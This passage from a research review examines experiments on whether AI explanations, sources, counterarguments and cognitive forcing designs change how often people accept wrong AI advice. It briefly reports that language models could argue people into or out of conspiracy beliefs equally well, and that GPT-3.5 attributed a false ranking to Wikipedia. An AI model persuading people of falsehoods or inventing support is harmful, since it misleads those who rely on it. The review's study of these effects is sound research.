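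Explanations made the AI seem more transparent, but their correlations with trust (0.097) and assigned responsibility (0.100) were too small to rule out chance in a sample of this size. Even if the mediation model is right, the increase in perceived transparency would account for only about a tenth of a harmful switch per person. The experiment therefore suggests a plausible way that explanations could make people less careful, but it doesn't establish that they did.

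### Advice split into parts

In their used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues varied the written explanations and also whether participants saw the separate assessments behind the advice. GPT-5.1 assessed each asking price from the photographs alone, from the technical specifications alone and from both together. Everyone saw the overall recommendation, and half of the participants also saw the two partial assessments. Mishra and colleagues expected the partial assessments to help most when they disagreed, because people would then have a reason to look more closely.

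| Partial assessments | Correct advice accepted, hidden and shown | Wrong advice accepted, hidden and shown |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | 70.8%, 80.0% | 62.5%, 75.0% |
| Disagreed | 68.8%, 69.4% | 53.8%, 53.3% |

People accepted more advice, both correct and wrong, when they could see that the partial assessments agreed, but seeing them disagree didn't help people reject wrong advice. Across all the listings, showing the partial assessments raised acceptance of correct advice by about five points (p = .004) and of wrong advice by about six (p = .040). This is firmer evidence of increased overreliance than most experiments on explanations provide, because the researchers assigned the display at random and directly tested its effect on acceptance of wrong advice. The 12.5-point rise when the assessments agreed is less precise because it is based on only eight listings with wrong advice.

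Participants seem to have treated agreement between the partial assessments as confirmation, but it gave them no reason to trust the advice more. Both assessments came from the same model, which could make the same mistake twice. The researchers had also chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the partial assessments agreed.

For the same reason, participants weren't wrong to ignore disagreement between the assessments. Someone who rejected the advice whenever the assessments disagreed would have rejected three correct recommendations for every wrong one. The disagreement could have helped only by prompting people to work out which assessment was better, and the display gave them little help with that. Even the written explanations contained only a separate justification for each assessment, with no account of why the two differed.

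In a system where disagreement does predict errors, people might come to use it as a warning, especially if they learned after each decision whether they had been right. Mishra and colleagues did not give this feedback. They suggest showing the partial assessments only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict means for the reliability of the advice.

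## Tests with written explanations from language models

A language model can defend its advice in fluent prose. Its explanation may include a date or figure that settles the question, but a model can also write a convincing explanation for a wrong answer. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had language models discuss conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could raise or lower people's belief substantially, depending on which side the researchers told them to argue, and the true side had no consistent advantage. The study tested persuasion, so it doesn't show how people treat advice on a decision, but it gives little reason to expect wrong arguments to sound worse than correct ones.

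A written explanation also does not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility (how coherent and understandable it seems to people) from its faithfulness (how closely it reflects the process behind the answer). An unfaithful explanation can still help someone check an answer if its facts are right, but people may mistake it for a record of the model's reasoning. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, watched 16 people use ChatGPT and interviewed them. Nine thought its responses gave an at least partly faithful account of how it reached its answers. Three others who knew a lot about language models firmly disagreed.

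### Fact-checking with GPT-3.5

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model that is now outdated. Each of 80 crowd workers judged whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims came from a game in which people used Wikipedia to write statements that would fool others, such as one about how many moons Neptune has and how many spacecraft have visited it.

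The model read ten Wikipedia paragraphs about each claim and wrote a short explanation that included its verdict, which was right for 78% of the claims. Some participants saw this explanation, some saw the ten paragraphs without any verdict, and some saw both. Another group saw two arguments from the model, one for each answer, without a verdict.

| Help (16 people each) | Accuracy when the model's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong | d′ |
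|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 0.25 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 0.91 |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% | 0.74 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 0.95 |
| Arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% | 0.76 |

The d′ values were calculated for this report from the group averages. A person counts as accepting the model's verdict whenever their answer matched it, even if they never saw the verdict.

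People who saw explanations accepted 65% of the model's wrong verdicts. Si and colleagues describe this as over-reliance on explanations, but no group saw the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone might have misled people just as often. Unaided participants gave the model's wrong answer 51% of the time, so the estimated effect of the verdict and explanation together is 14 points. With 16 people per group, the 95% interval for that effect runs from about −3 to +31 points.

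Overall accuracy was almost the same with explanations (74%) as with Wikipedia paragraphs (73%). People took one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half with paragraphs. But when the model was wrong, people with paragraphs gave the same wrong answer only 46% of the time. The extra reading seems to have given them some protection against the model's mistakes, though they made more errors on claims the model got right.

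Giving people both didn't clearly combine the advantages. People in this group took 2.7 minutes per claim, so they probably read the paragraphs, and most of those who rejected a wrong verdict said they did so because of the paragraphs. The group still accepted 57% of the wrong verdicts, 11 points more than people who saw only the paragraphs, though a difference this size could be due to chance in such small groups.

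Some wrong explanations contained contradictions that revealed the error. In one case, the model rejected a claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a former US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but then stated that he had died in Massachusetts and was buried in the Bronx, which is in New York. When people who saw only explanations rejected a wrong one, about 41% of their accounts mentioned a contradiction of this kind.

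### Explanations and sources from newer models

The main experiment by Kim and colleagues separated the effect of explanations from that of the advice. It used answers and explanations from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, which the researchers attributed to a fictional assistant called Theta. Each of the 308 participants, all US adults, answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants got right.

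Theta was wrong on half of the questions, and participants received no feedback. The researchers asked GPT-4o to explain why the correct answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. Some answers came with three links from Perplexity, an AI search engine. The linked pages were real and mostly accurate. Each participant saw every combination of correct or wrong answer, with or without an explanation, and with or without sources.

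| Shown with the answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers were shown alone, people accepted wrong ones more often than correct ones because the questions were chosen to be misleading. Explanations raised acceptance of correct answers by 8.8 percentage points and of wrong answers by 6.7 points, averaged over answers with and without sources.

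The paper gives a significance test for the effect on correct answers without sources (p = .002), but none for wrong answers alone. A rough calculation that treats all responses as independent gives a 95% interval of 2 to 11 points for the increase in overreliance. The experiment is some of the best evidence for the original finding, because the researchers assigned explanations at random and included a proper advice-only condition. But it used only 12 questions, and people might respond differently to questions they know more about.

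Explanations also made people less inclined to investigate. When Theta gave a wrong answer without sources, 65% of participants wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask if the answer had no explanation, compared with 28% if it had one. Participants were also more confident in their final answers when they saw an explanation, even though more of those answers were wrong.

Sources had a better effect than explanations. Without an explanation, they raised acceptance of correct answers by six percentage points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by ten, and the difference between these two effects was significant (p = .002). When an explanation was present, adding sources lowered overreliance, the share of wrong answers people accepted, from 82.8% to 76.9%, about the same as for answers with neither.

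Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source, and people clicked on at least one link in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked still answered correctly only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click and 20% when there were no links. Clicking probably helped, but more careful people may also have been more likely to click.

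Whether to show an explanation as well as sources depends on how often the AI is right. Adding an explanation to sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects were the same for an AI with a different accuracy, adding an explanation would improve people's overall accuracy whenever the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. GPT-4o was usually more accurate than Theta, which was right 50% of the time, so explanations could have made GPT-4o's users more accurate overall while also making them accept more of its mistakes.

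Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent and 83.3% when it was consistent (p = .002). Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers were inconsistent. In one, Theta answered that more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but the figures it gave showed a share of about half. The researchers did not add the contradictions at random, so something else about those three questions may have made the answers easier to reject. If contradictions do help people spot mistakes, they would find it harder to spot those of a model that explains its wrong answers more consistently.

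### Evidence inside the task

If people seldom follow links, putting the evidence beside the advice might help more. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, tested explanations in a fact-checking task where two short evidence documents were always one click away on the same screen. The language model Qwen2.5-14B had used these documents to reach its verdicts. Sun, a co-author, reports the same experiment with additional analyses in her 2026 doctoral thesis, so the two publications count as one test.

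The researchers assigned 208 crowd workers to three groups. Everyone saw the model's verdict and a certainty score. One group also saw an explanation of the verdict. Another saw an explanation of the certainty score that showed where the evidence supported or contradicted the claim. The third group instead saw a sentence repeating the verdict and score. Each person judged eight claims, and the model was wrong about four of them. For example, it concluded that all tea bags contain harmful microplastics.

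| Group | Correct verdicts used | Wrong verdicts used | Opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 83% |
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 57% |
| Explanation of the certainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 55% |

All but three people opened at least one document, and 64% opened both documents for every claim. This was much more common than clicking on links in the earlier experiment. Warren and colleagues suggest several reasons, including that the evidence was easier to access and the task seemed more serious. But explanations made people check the evidence less thoroughly, perhaps because they served as summaries of it.

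Overreliance did not differ significantly between the three groups (p = .307). Warren and colleagues infer that explanations need not cause overreliance when people can see the evidence. But the experiment had no group without access to evidence, so it can't show that seeing the evidence mattered. Based on the published test result, explaining the verdict could have changed overreliance by anything from a fall of about 5 points to a rise of about 13. An increase as large as the one in the GPT-4o experiment is well within that range.

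The task also makes it hard to attribute the low rates of overreliance to the evidence. Participants chose between using the AI's verdict and doing more research, so they could reject a verdict without knowing or saying whether the claim was true. Some may have chosen more research only because they were unsure.

It is also unclear whether people who used the evidence were better at rejecting wrong advice. In Sun's additional analyses, people followed the AI 50% of the time when they said they had used the evidence and 64% when they said they hadn't. These figures combine correct and wrong verdicts, so the evidence may have helped people catch mistakes, or doubtful people may have both read more and rejected more advice of every kind. No analysis in either publication separates the two possibilities.

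The certainty score didn't help either. People relied on 63% of the verdicts with high scores and 47% of those with low scores, but the researchers had chosen the claims so that the model was equally likely to be wrong in both cases. Anyone guided by the score would have accepted more of the wrong verdicts with high scores and doubted more of the correct ones with low scores.

### How much one-sided explanations raise acceptance

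The experiments with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-14B, together with the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, give four comparisons between advice alone and advice with a written argument for it. The table shows the change in acceptance in percentage points.

| Comparison | Model | Change for correct advice | Change for wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, without sources | GPT-4o | +11.0 | +4.6 |
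| Kim and colleagues, with sources | GPT-4o | +6.5 | +8.7 |
| Warren and colleagues, verdict explained | Qwen2.5-14B | +3.3 | +4.0 |
| Mishra and colleagues | GPT-5.1 | +4.7 | +2.3 |

Explanations increased acceptance of both correct and wrong advice in every case. Across the three experiments, the average increase in overreliance, weighted by approximate precision, was about five percentage points (95% interval roughly 1.5 to 8.6). This estimate is rough because the experiments used different tasks and most of the information comes from one experiment.

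Tests of one-sided written explanations seem to reproduce the original finding, though the effect is modest. Acceptance of correct and wrong advice rose by similar amounts, so people seem to have become more willing to accept advice but not much better or worse at telling whether it was correct.

The explanations of certainty in the experiment by Warren and colleagues, which mentioned evidence on both sides, are a partial contrast. People who saw them used slightly less advice of both kinds than people who saw no explanations, but the differences were well within the margin of error. A more deliberate use of two-sided explanations had a clearer effect.

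### Arguments for both answers

In the GPT-3.5 experiment, when the model was wrong, people who saw arguments for both answers gave the model's answer 44% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw its answer and a one-sided explanation (p = .009). When the model was right, the rates were 73% and 87% (p = .008). The two groups were almost equally good at distinguishing the model's correct answers from its wrong ones (d′ = 0.76 with two-sided arguments and 0.74 with one-sided explanations). By this measure, the two-sided version made people less likely to give the model's answer but no better at telling when it was right. Bansal and colleagues had seen a similar reduction in agreement when they explained two answers instead of one.

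Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided arguments raise people's accuracy by 21 points on claims the model gets wrong and lower it by 14 points on claims it gets right, so they improve overall accuracy only if the model is right less than 60% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 78% of the time. At that rate, people with two-sided arguments would have scored about 69%, compared with 74% for those with one-sided explanations.

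The comparison also added a counterargument and removed the model's verdict at the same time, so people who saw both arguments may have followed the verdict less because they weren't shown it. A fairer test of counterarguments would keep the verdict on screen and add the case against it.

In about 42% of their accounts of how they chose between the arguments, participants said they had picked the more convincing side. This can fail when a model's argument for the wrong side includes made-up support. For example, an argument for the false claim that Joe Torre ranks third among baseball managers by number of wins repeated that ranking and attributed it to Wikipedia, though he ranks fifth. In another 27% of the accounts, both arguments had pointed to the same answer, because GPT-3.5 sometimes supported the opposite side from the one it was assigned. This was a useful clue, but people wouldn't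 have it with a model that always argued for its assigned side.

### Explanations matched to people's trust

An AI could adapt its arguments to people's trust, supporting its advice when they trust it too little and questioning it when they trust it too much. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested this idea in *Adjust for Trust*, with experiments first released in 2025. Laypeople answered two-option school science questions, and doctors chose among four possible diagnoses for made-up patients. Each condition had 30 laypeople or 20 doctors.

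Participants worked through 30 problems in the two-step procedure, with a confidence score beside the AI's answer. After learning each correct answer, they rated from 0 to 10 how much they trusted the AI to help them. That rating determined what they saw with the next recommendation. In most of the experiments, the AI was a simulation whose accuracy the researchers controlled, and GPT-4o wrote the explanations.

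Doctors relied on the AI more when they trusted it more. Without explanations, they accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. These figures, like the others from these experiments, cover only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

When trust was 4 or lower, the adaptive version added a supporting explanation of three or four sentences. When trust was 9 or 10, it added a counter-explanation, which kept the recommendation but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong. The researchers tested both kinds of explanation in three settings: with doctors, with laypeople using a well-calibrated AI, and with laypeople using an overconfident AI. The ranges below cover all three settings and compare the adaptive version with no explanation at the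 same level of trust.

| Trust | Explanation added | Fall in the targeted error | Fall in total inappropriate reliance | Rise in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Supporting | underreliance, 13–31% | 9–38% | 10–19% |
| High | Counter-explanation | overreliance, 10–23% | 19–36% | 8–20% |

The abstract's "up to 38% reduction in inappropriate reliance" is the largest reduction from supporting explanations. It applies only when trust was low, and it counts overreliance and underreliance together. Counter-explanations reduced overreliance by at most 23%.

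The summed measure is still informative. It equals 100% minus the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong advice, so greater scepticism of all advice would have changed it little. Its decline suggests that people became better at telling good advice from bad. The two-sided arguments in the GPT-3.5 experiment did not produce this improvement.

Other features of the design could explain part of the improvement. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and a forced pause without an explanation also reduced inappropriate reliance when trust was high. The wait may matter because people often skip explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), 87% of participants missed an instruction hidden in an explanation of how the AI had weighed the data. The AI had agreed with their first answer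 in that case, so they had little reason to read on.

The comparisons at low and high trust are also less reliable than comparing whole randomised groups. An explanation on one problem can change how much someone trusts the AI on the next, so the people and problems in the low-trust cases may differ between conditions. Samples of 20 doctors make such differences more likely.

Showing supporting explanations all the time made doctors less accurate. Showing counter-explanations all the time helped less than showing them adaptively, and with the overconfident AI, people whose trust was high did worse with constant counter-explanations than with no explanation. So counterarguments can reduce overreliance, but adding them to every recommendation doesn't reliably help.

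Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the test on the science questions with a real language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and 30 people in each of two groups. The adaptive version reduced underreliance at low trust from 65% to 44% and overreliance at high trust from 56% to 42%. The model wrote ten chains of reasoning for each question, and the counter-explanation came from one that reached the other answer. If none did, people saw no counter-explanation.

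Using this method outside an experiment requires estimating how much someone trusts the AI. The researchers tried to do this from people's earlier decisions and the AI's record, but none of their methods reliably identified moments of high or low trust. An AI could ask people directly, but in these experiments people rated it after learning the correct answer. People making real decisions often don't learn the answer until much later, if at all.

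## The first cognitive forcing experiment

Srinivasan and Thomason found that making people wait before they answered could help even without an explanation. Forced pauses are one form of cognitive forcing, which *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) brought into research on AI advice.

### An idea from medical diagnosis

The term "cognitive forcing" comes from emergency medicine. Croskerry (2003), in *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking*, attributed most diagnostic errors in emergency departments to faulty thinking and proposed teaching doctors mental habits to counter it. For instance, a doctor who finds one injury on an X-ray might learn to always look for a second. Buçinca and colleagues distinguish this kind of teaching from cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt people while they are deciding, for example with a checklist, a required pause,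 or a rule that the doctor must first exclude another diagnosis.

Both are based on dual-process theory, which divides thinking into a fast, automatic mode that relies on shortcuts (System 1) and a slow, deliberate one (System 2). According to *Clinical Reasoning in Forensic Psychiatry*, some of the theory's proponents found this division too simple and now write of Type 1 and Type 2 processes. Slow thinking takes effort, and *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which people preferred to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

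Buçinca and colleagues argue that people follow or ignore an AI based on a general impression of its competence, rather than by examining each explanation as designers expect. They add that the mere presence of explanations can improve that impression. On this view, forcing people to think should make them look at what an explanation contains.

This can only work if people's mistakes come from too little thought rather than too little knowledge, which is disputed in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, concludes that biases and gaps in knowledge contribute about equally to diagnostic failures. *The Causes of Errors in Clinical Reasoning* (2016) reports that teaching people to recognise biases does not reduce errors, whereas helping them reorganise their knowledge has small but consistent benefits.

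Tests of cognitive forcing in medicine have had modest results too. In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) gave 145 medical students a 90-minute seminar on two common biases. Weeks later, these students did no better than 46 untrained students on cases designed to trigger the biases. The researchers had not assigned the groups at random. Buçinca and colleagues cite this trial to support their view that interrupting people during a decision works better than teaching them beforehand, but the trial tested only the teaching.

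O'Sullivan and Schofield (2019), in *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias*, tested an on-screen checklist that interrupted participants after each case. Doctors and medical students who had to complete it solved 2.8 of ten cases on average, compared with 3.1 for those without it. About three quarters of the recruits dropped out or gave unusable answers, so the trial could have missed a modest benefit. Staal, Hooftman and Gunput (2022), in *Effect on diagnostic accuracy of cognitive reasoning tools for the workplace setting*, later pooled 26 studies of a wider range of reasoning tools and estimated a small improvement in accuracy.

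### The meal task

Buçinca and colleagues showed crowd workers photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that had a similar flavour but fewer carbohydrates. Workers picked the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten options, so random guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1% of the time.

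A simulated AI gave the advice and was right for 75% of the meals. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognised and its top four replacements, with the estimated carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and recommended removing an ingredient that contained few. A participant could have caught such a mistake by comparing the ingredient list with the photograph and noticing, for example, that a pile of rice on the plate was missing from the list.

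The paper reports six designs:

- **No AI.** Participants saw only the photograph and the two lists.
- **Explanation.** The advice and its explanation appeared at once.
- **Uncertainty.** This added the AI's confidence as a percentage, but only when the AI was unsure.
- **On demand.** Participants had to click a button to see the advice and explanation.
- **Update.** This was the two-step procedure, with the advice and explanation shown after the participant's own answer.
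- **Wait.** A message claimed for 30 seconds that the AI was processing the image, and then the advice and explanation appeared.

The last three are the forcing designs. Buçinca and colleagues compared them as a group with the explanation and uncertainty designs, called the ordinary designs below. Each participant used two designs and answered 12 scored questions with each. In the designs that used AI, the advice was wrong on three of the 12. The analysis covers 199 people, who earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes of work. The top performer in each of three batches also received a $3 bonus.

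### Fewer wrong recommendations accepted

The effect of forcing depends on which part of the decision one counts. The table shows what people did when the advice was wrong:

| Response to wrong advice | Ingredient to remove (ordinary, forcing) | Full decision (ordinary, forcing) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 64%, 48% | 30%, 26% |
| Gave the correct answer | 8%, 27% | 3%, 9% |
| Gave another wrong answer | 27%, 26% | 68%, 65% |

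Overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient to remove fell by 16 percentage points (p = .003, 95% interval roughly 6 to 26 points). The standardized mean difference (the gap between the averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.36. Other mistakes were about as common as before, so the people who stopped following the AI mostly found the right ingredient.

Overreliance on the full decision, a stricter measure that counts only people who accepted both parts of the wrong advice, fell from 30% to 26%. The fall was not significant, and the interval runs from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 4. With the ordinary designs, people accepted the wrong ingredient 64% of the time but both parts only 30% of the time. In the other 34% of cases, they removed the ingredient the AI had named but chose a different replacement. They had still followed the AI's mistake, so the first part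 of the decision is the better test of whether people noticed it.

Forcing only partly offset the harm from wrong advice. People without AI found the right ingredient for 49% of the same meals, compared with 27% for people in the forcing designs and 8% in the ordinary ones. The gap looks especially odd for the update design, where people answered without help before seeing the AI's advice. About half of them should have had the right ingredient at that point. If they ended up near the 27% average for the forcing designs, many must have given up a correct answer. The paper does not report their first answers.

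### No gain in overall accuracy

Across all questions, people using AI found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They got the full decision right 33% of the time with forcing and 35% without it. Neither difference was significant. People without AI found the right ingredient 42% of the time and got the full decision right 17% of the time.

The advice was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so catching more mistakes would by itself have raised overall accuracy on the ingredient by almost five points. Accuracy rose by only one point because people also rejected more correct advice, as Vasconcelos and colleagues note. Buçinca and colleagues do not tabulate those rejections, but their averages imply that acceptance of the correct ingredient fell from about 72% to 67%. Acceptance of the wrong one fell by three times as much, so d′ rises from roughly 0.2 to 0.5.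 Forcing seems to have made people somewhat better at telling correct advice from wrong, and more reluctant to accept either.

At these rates, forcing would raise accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 80% of the time. Underreliance was a larger problem than overreliance in this task. With the ordinary designs, people rejected a correct ingredient in about 21% of all decisions and accepted a wrong one in about 16%. Someone who always copied the AI would have scored 75%.

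The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, but only about 44 people used each design, judging by the published numbers of decisions, and each person received just three pieces of wrong advice. The margin of error for a difference in overreliance between two designs is about 14 points, nearly as large as the effect of forcing itself. A designer therefore can't tell from this experiment whether a button would work as well as a 30-second wait.

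### Ratings of the designs

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to dislike the designs that made them think. After each set of questions, participants rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the AI, how much they would like to use the system often, how difficult the task was and how complex the system was.

| Average rating | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | 3.91 | 3.72 |
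| Would use often | 3.78 | 3.62 |
| Task difficulty | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| System complexity | 2.64 | 2.95 |

Only the difference in complexity was significant. According to the abstract, people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for that claim is mainly correlations between ratings and performance. When the advice was wrong, people who trusted the AI less and liked the system less did better, and people who found the task harder were more likely to identify the right ingredient.

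These correlations could arise without any effect of the designs, because someone who distrusts AI will give it a low rating and also reject more of its mistakes. The experiment also could not rank the individual forcing designs by effectiveness or popularity, since they did not differ significantly on either. It gives fair evidence that forcing makes a system seem more complicated, and weaker evidence that people must dislike a design for it to reduce their overreliance.

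Later accounts have made the trade-off sound more certain. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes stricter forcing as improving the quality of decisions but reducing usability, and attributes the fall in overreliance to making people consider why a suggestion might be wrong. In the first experiment, none of the three designs included an instruction to do that, and overall accuracy did not improve.

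### Who benefited

The researchers also tested whether forcing mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. They measured this enjoyment with four items from the Need for Cognition questionnaire and split participants at the median score.

| When the advice was wrong | High scorers (ordinary, forcing) | Low scorers (ordinary, forcing) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the wrong ingredient | 77%, 57% | 50%, 37% |
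| Found the right ingredient | 8%, 29% | 9%, 26% |
| Got the full decision right | 2%, 11% | 3%, 6% |

Both groups identified the right ingredient significantly more often with forcing, by similar amounts. On the full decision, the gain was significant for high scorers (p = .002) but not for low scorers. Overreliance when identifying the ingredient also fell significantly only among high scorers.

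Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing benefited high scorers more and might widen the gap between the groups. But the paper does not report a test of the difference between the two groups' gains, and a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other doesn't show that the groups differ. For the full decision, high scorers gained about six points more than low scorers, with a margin of error of about eight points. For finding the ingredient, they gained four points more, with a margin of about 15. The data are compatible with a real difference between the groups or none.

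More surprisingly, the table shows that with the ordinary designs, people who enjoy thinking accepted far more wrong advice than people who don't. They also accepted more correct advice, about 85% compared with 57%, and were more accurate overall. The theory would suggest that people low in Need for Cognition accept more advice, since they are supposed to rely more on shortcuts such as trusting an authority. Low scorers more often chose an ingredient that was neither correct nor the AI's suggestion, so some of them may have paid little attention to the AI or to the meal.

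High scorers also trusted the AI less in the forcing designs (3.56 compared with 3.89) and were less willing to use the system, while low scorers' ratings did not differ significantly. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people who dislike effortful thinking might therefore accept, and benefit from, stricter forms of forcing.

### Exclusions and unreported designs

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people and excluded 49 who had chosen to remove an ingredient that wasn't on the plate in more than 55% of the questions. A rule like this was reasonable, since these people got every question wrong, but it may have affected the designs unequally. Careless people who copied the AI would never be excluded, because the AI always named an ingredient on the plate. Careless people who had to answer first, or who didn't bother to click the button, might guess at random and often be excluded. Removing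 more careless people from the forcing designs could exaggerate the rise in correct answers, but not the fall in overreliance, because people who guess at random seldom agree with the AI. Buçinca and colleagues don't report which designs the excluded people had used.

The analysis excluded another 12 people because they had used only exploratory designs. The paper does not describe these three designs or report their results. If they were also attempts at cognitive forcing and had failed, the published average would make the approach look more reliable than it was.

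### The missing comparison

The experiment had no advice-only condition, so it can't show whether explanations raised overreliance. Buçinca and colleagues don't claim that it does. In their abstract, they attribute the idea that explanations might increase overreliance to earlier studies.

Others have nevertheless cited the experiment as evidence about explanations. Vasconcelos and colleagues include it among the findings that explanations fail to reduce overreliance, but it can't show that either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes cognitive forcing as reducing uncritical acceptance of advice more reliably than explanations do. This treats the two as alternatives, but the forcing designs in this experiment included the same explanations as the ordinary designs.

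The missing condition also leaves open why forcing worked. Buçinca and colleagues wanted it to make people examine the explanations, but people may instead have worked out their own answer and compared it with the advice. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest another explanation, that forcing changes how much effort each way of deciding takes. An experiment that varied both forcing and explanations could separate the first two possibilities. If forcing reduced overreliance just as much when people saw the advice alone, the explanations would have contributed little to the effect.

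## Later tests of cognitive forcing

The meal experiment did not establish whether forcing works without an explanation or which kind of forcing works best. Later experiments provide evidence on both questions, but all are conceptual replications that used other tasks and ways of making people think. They also differ in what the comparison group saw and whether they measured how often people rejected correct advice.

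### Partial explanations

In the two experiments in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network with links of different lengths, and 210 people corrected spelling and grammar mistakes in short texts. Everyone saw a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none. A partial explanation should act as cognitive forcing because people have to work out the rest themselves.

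This design differs greatly from the 2021 designs, in which people waited, clicked a button or answered first. But it includes the advice-only condition that Buçinca and colleagues left out. People with partial explanations accepted fewer incorrect suggestions than people with none, and full explanations reduced overreliance more.

The result supports cognitive forcing as a remedy, since a design meant to make people think did better than plain advice. It also counts against the claim that explanations raise overreliance, because people who saw full explanations accepted fewer wrong suggestions than those who saw none. Vasconcelos and colleagues had found the same pattern with mazes, which resemble these tasks in that people can check an answer with some work.

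It is less clear that forcing caused the improvement. A partial explanation adds information to the bare suggestion and leaves a gap for people to fill, while a full explanation adds more information and leaves no gap. If filling the gap were the main benefit, partial explanations should have done at least as well as full ones. The order of the results is what we would expect if people did better with more information. Forcing may still have helped a little, but not enough to make up for the missing information. To isolate the effect of forcing, researchers could show everyone the full explanation in the end but have half of them fill in part of it first.

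The finding concerns incorrect suggestions, so it doesn't by itself show that people got better at telling good suggestions from bad.

### Psychiatric risk decisions

The most direct failure of cognitive forcing was in an experiment where 373 participants judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. According to *AI Watchdog*, Vejandla and colleagues (2026) tested three forcing designs, and none reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced. The failure was most pronounced among participants low in Need for Cognition.

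This experiment had almost twice as many participants as the 199 in the meal task analysis, so it is harder to dismiss as too small. But bias is different from overreliance. A recommendation can bias people by moving their judgments in one direction, for example towards seeing patients as more dangerous. A reduction in that bias doesn't show whether people accepted fewer wrong recommendations or whether they also rejected sound ones.

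The task may explain the failure. In the meal experiment, someone who stopped to think could see that the AI had overlooked the rice on the plate. A patient's file doesn't show whether the patient will become violent, however carefully someone reads it. Fok and Weld made the same point about predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. If forcing works by making people look more closely, it can't help much when a closer look wouldn't reveal the mistake.

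### Advice on demand and answering first

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested two designs similar to those of 2021. Participants saw two photographs of male faces and decided whether they showed the same person. A face-recognition model gave them advice, which was correct for 92.5% of the pairs. The researchers recruited people living in Germany through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and promised a bonus to the top 10% of performers. They told participants that the AI could be wrong but not how often, and gave no feedback.

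In the first experiment, 80 people judged 160 pairs. They saw the AI's answer on screen for half of the pairs and could press a key to see it for the other half. The key-press condition is close to the on-demand design in the meal experiment, except that the AI gave no explanation.

A later experiment with 86 people used a variant of the two-step procedure. Participants answered unaided and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their answer. For other pairs, the same people saw the AI's answer from the start or worked without AI.

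| Forcing design | Final answer matched the AI's correct answer (shown at once, forcing) | Final answer matched the AI's wrong answer (shown at once, forcing) |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | 95.6%, 94.9% | 30%, 23% |
| Answer first | 94.0%, 95.7% | 28%, 38% |

The rates for the on-demand design are calculated from the published regression, for a typical participant and pair of faces. The other rates are calculated from the published shares of all decisions.

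Whether the AI was right or wrong, people matched its answers less often when they had to ask for them (p = .014) and more often when they answered first (p < .001). Their ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones (discrimination) did not change significantly. The d′ calculated from these rates went from 2.2 to 2.4 with advice on demand and from 2.1 to 2.0 with answering first, both well within the margin of error.

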